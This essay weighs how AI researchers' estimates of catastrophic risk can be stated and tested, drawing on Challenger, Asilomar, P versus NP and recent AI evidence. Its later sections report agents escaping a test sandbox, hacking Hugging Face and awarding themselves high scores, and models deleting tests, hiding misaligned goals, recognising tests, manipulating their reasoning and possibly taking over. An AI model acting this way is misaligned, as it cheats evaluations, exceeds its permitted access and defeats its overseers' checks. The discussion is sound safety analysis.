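A government has to decide whether to act even if it refuses to name a probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety rule would cost a country $2 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost it $10 trillion. The rule is worth its price if the risk is above 0.04%. A government that weighs only these costs and rejects the rule is acting as if the risk is lower than that.

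This shows that doing nothing isn't neutral, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. That approach can justify some policies, but not a costly one that is worthwhile only if the risk is substantial.

Not every decision has to rest on a probability. A jury can acquit someone without believing he is probably innocent, because the burden of proof is on the prosecution. Governments could similarly put the burden on whoever wants to restrict AI. But courts place it on the prosecution partly because most people think convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one, and with AI the worse mistake may be failing to restrict it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and introduce better safeguards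 afterwards.

Even an accurate p(doom) might be the wrong number for the decision, because it includes a guess about what people will do. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid that people would be certain to divert. The risk of it killing everyone is close to zero only because people would act, so the low risk isn't a reason to do nothing. To judge a safety rule, a government needs to know how much the rule would change the risk.

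Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends giving probabilities to events that can happen only once, which some people say makes no sense. In his example, Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, gives a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached. Biden's presidency happens only once, but about 17% of the events to which the team gives a 17% chance do happen. An oil trader who used the team's figures would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander adds that anyone who still refuses to call the 17% a probability can give it another name and use it in exactly the same way.

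Alexander is right about this, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him. But the 17% is useful because the team has answered many other questions about politics and its numbers have matched what happened. In the same passage, Alexander gives his own 20% "shmrobability" that AI will destroy all humans before 2100, and asks readers to treat it like any other probability. They can use it that way in calculations, but they don't have the same reason to rely on it as on the 17%, because nobody has checked a set of similar forecasts.

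Alexander also replies to the complaint that giving a number implies more knowledge than anyone has. He describes a coin known to be fair, a coin known to be biased in an unknown direction, and a mysterious process with two outcomes arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The probability of heads is 50% for each, though we know much more about the first. The number describes how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

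A researcher who says 10% isn't necessarily claiming to have measured anything, but even a rough figure can be informative. Alexander points out that "very unlikely" describes both landing on Pluto and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, though the second would require entirely new physics. A researcher who says "somewhere between 1% and 30%" is telling listeners that she doesn't think the risk is one in a million.

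People who hear only an expert's probability can't tell how much new evidence should change it. Someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who thinks every possible bias is equally likely should both give heads a 50% chance on the first toss. After three heads in a row, the first person should still say 50%, but the second should now say 80%. Similarly, two researchers might both give a claim about AI a 10% chance, one because of a well-tested theory and the other because of a hunch. A surprising experiment should usually change the second researcher's estimate much more.

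Alexander's reply is weaker where he claims that someone with no knowledge at all about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. If we ask such a person whether AI will kill everyone, enslave everyone or do neither, the same reasoning gives each outcome a third, so ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability. His main point still holds, because people do know some relevant things, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world.

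He also compares citing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% to citing climatologists' belief in global warming because, he says, both beliefs point to arguments that a listener can look up. Both do, and that is a good reason to read Bengio. But climatologists have measurements and models that lead to their conclusion, whereas Bengio gives reasons to worry but probably no calculation that leads to 20% rather than 2%.

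### Questions that science can ask but not answer

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described a similar problem in *Science and trans-science* (1972). He called a question of fact trans-scientific if it can be stated in scientific language but science can't answer it.

One of his examples is whether a small dose of radiation causes mutations. Regulators at the time accepted a yearly public exposure of about 150 millirems. If the effect is proportional to the dose, that dose would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. An experimenter would need about 8 billion mice to confirm this directly with 95% confidence.

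Another is the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor. Engineers can list the ways parts might fail, look up how often each part fails, and calculate a probability, say one in ten million per reactor per year. To check that estimate, they would have to run about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and even then they should expect only one accident. Weinberg adds that nobody can prove the engineers have thought of everything that could go wrong.

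The disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 both happened within roughly the first 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. At a risk of one in ten million per reactor-year, the chance of even one such accident by then would have been about 0.15%. The one-in-ten-million figure wasn't meant for every design, and Chernobyl's was unusually dangerous. But a detailed model can be badly wrong if it omits a way of failing, so having a model isn't always much better than having a hunch.

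*Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to the journal that published Weinberg's article of the same name, suggests separating questions science could never answer from those it can't answer yet. Both kinds come up in the dispute over AI. Researchers can't yet tell whether an alignment method will work on much more capable systems, but they will be able to test it as such systems appear. They will never be able to measure the chance of human extinction by counting how often it happens.

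Weinberg thought that scientists' most important duty in such debates was to say where science ends. He complained that neither side in the dispute over low doses of radiation would admit that the question was unresolvable. He still wanted scientists to speak about matters beyond that line, because they know a lot about the surrounding facts and can bring some discipline to the argument. He favoured hearings in which experts with opposing views answer questions in front of the people who have to decide.

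Weinberg also wanted the public involved, even though open discussion can make a remote accident sound likely. Soviet engineers had thought a catastrophic accident so implausible that they built pressurised-water reactors without containment shells, the structures that hold in radioactive material. American engineers, under much more public scrutiny, kept adding safety systems. Weinberg thought this was an advantage, and by 1972 the Soviet engineers were adding shells to their newer pressurised-water reactors.

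By this standard, Hubinger can tell a hearing what his team has observed and which safety methods depend on people being able to check a model's work. He should say that his "more than 10%" estimate goes beyond what science can establish. Those holding the hearing could still consider it as an informed judgement and ask a similarly knowledgeable sceptic to respond.

### Challenger, Asilomar and P versus NP

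On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would be too stiff to seal properly in the freezing weather. On the coldest previous launch, when the joints were at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had leaked past some of the seals. NASA managers replied that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he couldn't quantify his concern when asked, and knew only that launching in such cold was a move "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

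The engineers had better data than they realised, because they had concentrated on the flights with damaged seals and paid too little attention to the others. There was O-ring damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of about twenty warmer ones. In 1989 the statistician Siddhartha Dalal and two colleagues used the data from before the accident to estimate that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic seal failure. So Boisjoly's worry had a basis even though he couldn't put a number on it, and someone could have calculated one from the data available at the time.

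The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost. That is about 1 loss in 68 flights, which is close to the engineers' estimate and more than a thousand times the managers' estimate.

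Biologists had a vaguer worry in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Some colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. They had no evidence that this would happen, but they couldn't rule it out. In 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers to postpone certain experiments, and researchers generally did. The next February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume. Experiments that seemed riskier would need stricter precautions, including secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

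Biologists then tested the fear. In one experiment, they exposed mice to bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus and found that this was far less infectious than exposure to the virus itself. The American authorities began relaxing their rules in the late 1970s and soon exempted most experiments. Laboratories worldwide have since done this kind of work without causing any known epidemic. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 request, came to regard it as a mistake.

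The fear was exaggerated, at least for most of the experiments, but the precautions may still have been reasonable. Berg and his colleagues had said only that they couldn't rule out disaster, not that it was likely, and waiting several months to find out more was a fairly small burden.

Most computer scientists have believed for much longer, without an accepted proof, that P is not equal to NP. P is, roughly, the set of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the set of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time doesn't grow too steeply as the problem gets bigger. RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie* gives the example of a sudoku, which can take hours to solve but only a moment to check. If P equals NP, every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Researchers know of thousands of problems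 in NP for which a single fast method would make P equal NP. The main evidence that P is not equal to NP is that, after decades of trying, they haven't found a fast method for any of these problems.

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled his colleagues three times. Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* contains the third poll, from 2019, and the figures from the first two.

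| Poll | Replies | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Other answers | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 30 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 14 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 0 | 88% |

Among people who chose a side, the share who believe that P differs from NP hardly changed between 2002 and 2019. The share among all respondents rose from 61% to 88%, which *Guess Which Way?* (2024) interprets as growing confidence, but 22 people in 2002 said they didn't know, while Gasarch's 2019 online form offered a choice of yes or no. Experts were much more united, with 99% choosing P ≠ NP in 2019.

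Gasarch also asked people who believe P differs from NP to imagine hearing from three eminent colleagues that someone had resolved the question, but not how. About a fifth would then guess that P equals NP. Gasarch would too, because one clever method could prove that P equals NP tomorrow, whereas a proof that they differ seemed very far away. Researchers can therefore think one answer is more likely but expect that the other, if true, could be proved sooner. They have been poor at predicting when a proof will come. In 2002, 17 of the 100 respondents expected an answer before 2020, and none came.

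Computer scientists rely in their daily work on the belief that P differs from NP, and much of cryptography would be at risk if it were false. They also leave room for doubt. The introduction to Gasarch's *The Second P =? NP Poll* passes on advice, probably from the computer scientist John Hopcroft, to spend the week trying to prove this but Friday afternoon trying to prove that P and NP are equal.

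P versus NP is still open, but AI companies have recently announced answers to two related questions. One is the exponential time hypothesis, which claims that the work needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. Most of the field accepted it, and Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 papers relied on it. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic announced a similar proof hours later. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that the new method is faster than exponential but still too slow to put 3-SAT in P, so it doesn't show that P equals NP.

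According to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*, Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, was surprised, and Ryan Williams, who had doubted it for years, felt vindicated.

The second question, VP versus VNP, is a version of P versus NP for algebraic formulas. On 23 November both companies published proofs that VP and VNP differ, as Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) also reports that Scott Aaronson now feels, for the first time, that a proof that P differs from NP may not be far away.

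Both companies checked all these proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. Aaronson therefore presumes that such proofs are correct unless he hears otherwise, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026). Experts still have to check that the formal statements match the original questions, and at the time of these reports nobody had announced a full human review of either result. If the results hold, computer scientists' prevailing belief was wrong about the exponential time hypothesis and right about VP and VNP. In both cases, they held the belief in large part because very capable people had failed to find a fast method.

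### How each case differs from alignment

We can't learn from these stories how often worried experts are right. People remember Boisjoly because Challenger was destroyed, and few remember engineers who objected to a launch that went well. Challenger's last launch was the shuttle program's 25th. If Thiokol's engineers had opposed 20 of those 25 launches, their objection would have been nearly useless as a warning, even though they were right about the last one. The cases do show that an expert can have a good reason to worry without being able to put a number on the risk, and that most of a field can agree and be wrong.

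The Thiokol engineers were judging a particular part that they had seen perform on earlier flights. They understood how cold might make it fail, and they were extrapolating from 53°F to around freezing. Alignment researchers have to extrapolate from present models to systems that may work quite differently. The engineers could also say they were waiting for a day at 53°F or warmer, while researchers who want to delay superintelligence have not agreed on a comparable threshold for going ahead.

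P versus NP is an exactly defined question with a fixed answer, and a correct proof would settle it. "Alignment is hard" has no exact definition, and it could be true of one way of building AI and false of another. Computer scientists can also wait for a proof without much danger, while companies may build superintelligence before anyone knows whether they can align it.

Asilomar is closer to alignment in one respect, because the biologists feared an accident that nobody had seen and had almost no data. But they could safely use mice to answer a narrower question about that risk. Alignment researchers' experiments may settle less, because a capable AI system, unlike a mouse, might behave differently if it knew it was in an experiment, and it might also fail in ways that weaker systems don't.

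## Does the evidence from AI systems bear the convictions out?

Researchers can't experiment on a superintelligence, but they can observe how AI systems behave as those systems become more capable. These observations have likelihood ratios, just as convictions do, so good behaviour has to count as evidence as well as bad. Anyone who became more worried when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026 should have been ready to become at least slightly less worried if the year had passed without such an incident. Some people treat bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as a sign that the danger hasn't arrived yet. Because they would be worried either way, the incident can't be their reason for worrying.

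### How hard alignment might be

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has drawn a graph of how hard alignment might be. The scale runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo Moon landings, to P versus NP. Engineers made steam engines safer largely by trial and error, because when a boiler burst they could work out why and build a better one. The Moon landings took years of planning and testing, since many parts had to work the first time a crew depended on them. P versus NP has gone unsolved for half a century, so more money and effort might not be enough. A person can assign probabilities to several of these levels and update them as evidence comes in.

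In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger argues that it is still very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program, though he is more doubtful that it is as hard as P versus NP. He calls most of today's models pretty well aligned, and if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and a typical human would each want after long reflection, he would probably pick Claude.

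He remains worried because developers' successes have come in cases they could check. Today a person can read what a model did, see that it cheated, and change the training. Some records are so long that people need another model's help to read them, but people can still understand everything in them. With a system much smarter than its supervisors, a person might read the whole record and not know whether anything was wrong. The successes so far are therefore weak evidence that developers could supervise such a system.

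Developers should have done about as well so far whether alignment is at the Apollo level or the steam-engine level. Their success is therefore only weak evidence for the easier level, but it is still some evidence, because even the checkable problems could have been hard to solve.

Hubinger also worries that models may behave well for the wrong reasons. In early 2024 he listed three ways this could happen and estimated the chance that each would be a catastrophic problem. One involves personas, the characters a model has learned to imitate from text, and the other two involve reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results.

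| How a model might become misaligned | Hubinger's estimate in early 2024 | His view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks produces an agent with goals of its own | 20–25% | Hardly encountered yet, and still the most worrying |

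Hubinger argues that companies would like an AI that can run a business for years, and that training it to do so rewards it for gaining money and influence. Enough of this training, he says, might produce an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals. If those goals differ from the developers', the agent has a reason to hide the difference until after its release. Once it hides the difference well, its behaviour earns full reward, so further training doesn't correct its goals. Hubinger thinks nobody has yet done enough of this training to find out whether he is right.

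If the three problems were independent, the midpoints of his 2024 estimates would imply a 37% chance that at least one proves catastrophic. With the lower figure for pretraining, the chance is 34%. The good news has hardly reduced the total because it concerns the problem that worried him least. (If the problems tend to occur together, both totals should be lower. Neither is an estimate of human extinction.)

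But he did lower an estimate after good news, which someone who reads every result as a sign of danger wouldn't do. In early 2023, he and his co-authors also argued that pretraining alone would probably produce a system that predicts text rather than one that pursues goals. That hopeful prediction has held up as models have grown, so he deserves some credit for it.

He also predicts that models' personas will change as the models become more capable. When a present model blackmails someone in a test, he thinks it is copying the AI villains of fiction, and it usually writes its plan down where researchers can read it. He expects a more capable model to imitate its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, and such a persona might hide bad intentions much better. But in ordinary tests, a model that hides its misalignment well looks the same as a model without any. Researchers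 would need another way to tell them apart before the prediction could count for or against him.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, is more hopeful. He wrote in January 2026 that alignment isn't solved but increasingly looks solvable. He has long argued that people only have to align an AI that is about as good at alignment research as they are. That AI can then do the remaining work of aligning a superintelligence, and people can check its results, which should be easier than producing them.

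Hubinger thinks this is a very good plan but doesn't want to depend on it. The AI doing the research has to be aligned too, which might require solving some of the hard problems first. It might also need a lot of human help just when the work becomes difficult, or need more time than a race between companies allows. And people who have never worked on the hard problems themselves won't be able to judge how well the AI is doing.

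Leike's plan depends heavily on whether checking alignment research is easier than producing it. Checking is easier in mathematics, which has let AI companies produce long proofs that a program can verify line by line. No program can verify a proposed method for aligning a superintelligence, and a method suggested by an AI could pass every test people know how to run and still fail later. The plan looks much better if alignment research breaks down into pieces that people can test separately, but nobody has shown yet that it does.

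Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is also fairly hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. It would help to know which test result would convince him that nobody can.

### Did the older worry predict anything?

The conviction that alignment is hard is much older than the systems in these examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about superintelligence for over twenty years. One of his main reasons is that people may not get a second chance. He called it "a large ask" to solve an unprecedented engineering problem "on the first critical try", according to *a transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

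In 2021 Yudkowsky debated alignment with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. Yudkowsky argued that an AI powerful enough to change the course of history would have to be very good at finding plans that work, and that this ability serves bad goals as well as good ones. Ngo thought AI might achieve a lot with narrower skills before it became that kind of planner. He also pressed Yudkowsky on what his theory had predicted in advance, because a theory that only explains results afterwards could probably have explained the opposite results too.

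Yudkowsky compared his position to that of a physicist who sees plans for a perpetual motion machine and knows it won't run, even if she can't say which part will stop it. A good theory can justify that kind of confidence, but the physicist's theory had made many successful predictions, and every earlier perpetual motion machine had failed. Yudkowsky's theory doesn't have a record like that. It mainly rules out controlling a superintelligent planner with ordinary training methods, which nobody has had a chance to try.

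The same debates led to at least one testable forecast. Christiano, who expected AI to improve more smoothly than Yudkowsky did, gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI met that deadline, so the result was about twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's. Yudkowsky deserves a little credit, but a forecast about how fast AI would improve doesn't show that he is right about alignment.

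Worried researchers had a clearer success with the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei, Olah, Christiano and three others warned that AI systems would exploit flaws in how people score them. In one of their examples, a robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess might switch off its cameras. Ten years later, coding agents exploit this kind of flaw when they delete tests they can't pass.

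This prediction supports only part of the conviction. The prediction is that training often rewards something slightly different from what developers want, and researchers now see this regularly. It doesn't imply that developers will be unable to fix the problem or that the consequences will be disastrous. Someone who thought in 2016 that alignment was at the steam-engine level could have made the same prediction and expected engineers to deal with each case as it came up.

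In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, says that the future Christiano now describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016, except for the timing. Mowshowitz means this as a point in Christiano's favour, and it is one if events since 2016 have matched the early part of the story and could easily have gone differently. But Mowshowitz is reconstructing what Christiano might have said in 2016, and a story can also stay the same for ten years because the people telling it never found a way to test it.

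### What the models have done

Emergent misalignment is one result that people on both sides have claimed as support. BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen* describes how Owain Evans and his colleagues gave a language model narrow training and found that it started praising dictators and offering malicious advice. In the best-known version, they trained the model on thousands of examples of code with hidden security flaws. The effect disappeared when the examples made clear that the user had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

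Before this, pessimists had said that training would produce goals nobody intended, but they mostly pictured goals nobody would recognise, and this model behaved more like a film villain. Optimists had hoped that a flaw in the training data would affect only closely related behaviour, but this one had much wider effects. Most researchers on either side had not predicted the result, and Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have either. He also called it possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that a model's good qualities are linked. If training on bad code makes a model worse in general, training it to be good in ways that people can check might also improve behaviour that they can't check.

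Hubinger hopes for something similar. He and his colleagues gave a model a set of documents describing an imaginary AI with a long list of quirks. They then trained the model to show some of those quirks, and it picked up the others too. He suggests doing the same with good traits.

Emergent misalignment should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of how hard alignment is. A few words of context removed the effect, which is mildly good news. But the effect surprised everyone, and that should make any optimist or pessimist who is sure what training will do to a much more capable system less confident.

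The Hugging Face incident fits the pessimists' expectations better. OpenAI was testing new models in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), the models found that cheating was the quickest way to finish their tasks, and that they would lose marks if the evaluators noticed. They reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them. Within a week they had taken control of part of OpenAI's systems and were giving themselves high scores.

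Pessimists had long expected that an AI trained to get high scores would try to get them by any means that worked, including breaking into the system that awards them. The incident is hard to explain for people who expected models to follow the spirit of their instructions. It is less of a problem for those who expected such failures and thought developers would catch and correct them. OpenAI did catch this one, nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

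But OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack, which had taken place on 11–13 July. By then Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. Trial and error worked for steam engines partly because a burst boiler is obvious. If developers need a week to notice that their agents have attacked another company, they can't rely on correcting mistakes as they happen.

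Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that agents with the same degree of misalignment but greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That conclusion depends on misalignment staying the same while abilities grow. If developers learn from this incident, the next models might be less inclined to cheat, or they might be just as inclined and better at concealing it.

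The agents' goal also matters, because they seem to have wanted good scores, which they could get without controlling the world. Christiano points out that, unlike in an attempted takeover, the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. A more capable agent that wanted to keep its high scores might see that people could take those scores away, which would give it a reason to stop them. Hubinger's argument about long tasks is about whether real systems will take that step, and the July incident doesn't settle the question.

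Good behaviour is much more common than any of this. Millions of people use these models every day, and the models generally do what their users mean, not just what they literally say. Optimists expected this from systems that learn from human writing and feedback. It makes the old worry that AI would take requests absurdly literally look less serious than it did in 2015. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky reply that they never doubted a powerful AI would understand what people want, only that it would care. That position is consistent, but if they would also expect an AI to understand and help people before a disaster, they can't count its helpfulness as evidence for either side.

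The tests themselves are also a growing problem. Hubinger sees signs that models are getting better at recognising when researchers are testing them. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an aligned model passes a safety test 95% of the time, and a misaligned one that can't recognise tests passes 30% of the time. The aligned model is then about three times as likely to pass. Now suppose the misaligned model recognises the test 80% of the time and always passes when it does. It will pass 86% of the time, so a pass will be almost no evidence that a model is aligned.

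According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ми створили інопланетний розум*, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, though he thinks safety is still falling behind capability. He may well be right about the improvement, but he also says OpenAI is losing one of its main ways of checking, which is reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This is becoming less useful because models are learning to manipulate their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

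Hubinger thinks the best way to get around this problem is to look inside the models, because a more capable model can get better at acting aligned, but it isn't clear that it can get better at not *thinking* about the act. He also wants researchers to deliberately build models with known flaws and test whether their methods find them. This would give researchers the clear feedback they lack when they study a model whose goals nobody knows. Repeatedly catching well-hidden flaws in very capable models would be good evidence that alignment is easier than he fears.

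### Is AI progress speeding up?

Amodei says the Hugging Face incident and the speed of recent AI progress changed his mind about slowing down AI. He says AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from. Studying alignment with them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

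Pachocki's worry began one night in mid-2023, when he and a colleague saw the first results suggesting that they could train models to reason at length. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that they stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than themselves within their lifetimes. They were right that the method would work, since reasoning models are now a large part of the industry. But he tells the story three years later, and researchers seldom write essays about methods that excited them and then failed.

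*An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as now having a "strong expectation", based on "internal results", that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. Those results may be excellent evidence, but outsiders can't see them. According to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*, he also believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He is in a good position to make that judgement, since it concerns his own company's unfinished work.

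Both men have commercial interests. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may gain more than its rivals from rules on speed. Saying that your AI is improving very quickly also helps attract investors. Amodei might therefore have written much of his essay even if progress had been ordinary, so measurements are better evidence.

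Anthropic and OpenAI have published some evidence. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI says its AI agents now do three days of work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

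Neither figure measures how much faster AI is improving. If Claude did 26% of the research instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half of the work to double the speed. The 1.35 estimate could be too low, because AI also helps people with the tasks they still lead and lets them try things they would not have had time for. It could also be too high, because people have to check what Claude does. OpenAI's three days of agent work could include many experiments that its researchers would never have thought worth their own time.

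This may be why Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report it published with the model ten days after Amodei's essay. Progress could still have been one and a half times as fast as before, which many people would call a large change. But the finding makes "drastically" hard to justify as a description of what Anthropic had measured by September. Later evidence may support Amodei better. In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed with Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if, as METR says, AI progress had doubled.

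Even a doubling wouldn't prove that the kind of recursive self-improvement people fear is under way, because AI could make research twice as fast once and then speed it up no further. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of models has to speed up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. To tell whether this is happening, researchers would need to check whether the speed keeps increasing over several generations.

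Amodei has made one prediction that can be checked later. *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* quotes a January 2026 essay in which he wrote that the current generation of AI "may be" only one to two years from building the next one by itself. If people are still doing most of that work in early 2028, he will have expected the change too soon. His "may be" allows for a later date, but the jump from 1% to 26% in six months is at least in the direction he expected.

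### Christiano's coin flip

In November 2026 Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto on why he thinks AI might take over. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots like ChatGPT possible, and led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In the transcript he and Wiblin published, he says the risk of an AI takeover is high within three years and meaningful within 6 to 12 months. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them.

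News reports often gave his estimate as 50%, but he attached a condition to it. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects people to be more careful, so he hopes the real chance is much lower, though he still calls the remaining risk exceptionally high. The estimate is for takeover, not extinction, but he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after it.

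Christiano acknowledges that he has no quantitative model or set of similar past cases behind the number, and that any figure is someone's subjective opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same points when they argue that governments should ignore such figures. Christiano instead concludes that he should explain his evidence in detail.

Paul Christiano says that current training produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. None of the current fixes is reliable yet. In an interview reported in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he accepts that the harm so far has been on a very small scale. His institute, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a theoretical backup in case present methods fail, and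 he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

The remaining evidence is about the pace of AI progress. Christiano argues that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October than people had in the previous decade, and asks what would happen if the same happened in machine learning, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He admits that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but companies are also investing far more in it.

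Those differences seem more important to me than he allows. An AI can write a thousand attempted proofs overnight, and a program can check which ones are correct. Testing whether a new training method works on large models requires training one, which can take weeks and cost millions of dollars however clever the AI is. Small experiments help, but their results don't always hold for larger models. The surge in mathematics is good evidence that AI can be very original when checking is quick, but weaker evidence about fields where checking is slow.

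Much of the argument then depends on a question Christiano asked in Toronto: what if the same kind of failure happens with the AI systems of 2028? For that failure to lead to a takeover, AI has to become powerful enough to defeat human institutions, developers have to fail to fix the cheating, the systems have to start treating people as obstacles, and their attempt to take over has to succeed. Researchers have observed an early version of the cheating, and they are extrapolating the growth in power from a real trend. The assumption that the trend will continue is a judgement, as are the remaining steps.

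If these four steps were all necessary, their probabilities would have to average about 84%, each given that the earlier steps had happened, for the overall probability to reach 50%. That is a lot of confidence in things nobody has seen. Christiano could reply that there are several routes to a takeover, so one missing step needn't prevent it. He could also say that the steps raise one another's probability, because a system powerful enough to win is more likely to try. Both replies are reasonable, but they also rest on judgement.

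Christiano's change of mind does count in his favour. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040, figures that Dwarkesh Podcast's *Preventing an AI takeover* called relatively modest. According to Patel, he now sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year. This shift suggests that he has seen something he didn't expect, whereas someone who had predicted imminent superintelligence every year since 2010 would be saying the same thing now whether or not anything had changed. Christiano also sits on OpenAI's safety committee and may have seen evidence that the public hasn't.

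We will soon be able to check part of this estimate. Suppose someone thinks Christiano is as likely to be right as a sceptic who gives the same event a 1% chance. If companies press ahead and no such AI exists by November 2027, that person should lower their credence in Christiano's view from 50% to about 40%. If one does exist by then, they should raise it to 97%.

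## How should a researcher state such a conviction, and how can it be checked?

In November 2027, people can check Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance, because he named an event and a date. They may still disagree about whether an AI that never tried to overthrow a government could have done so. Coxon's remark that an alien mind is "pretty terrifying" contains no prediction to check.

### Whether to give a number

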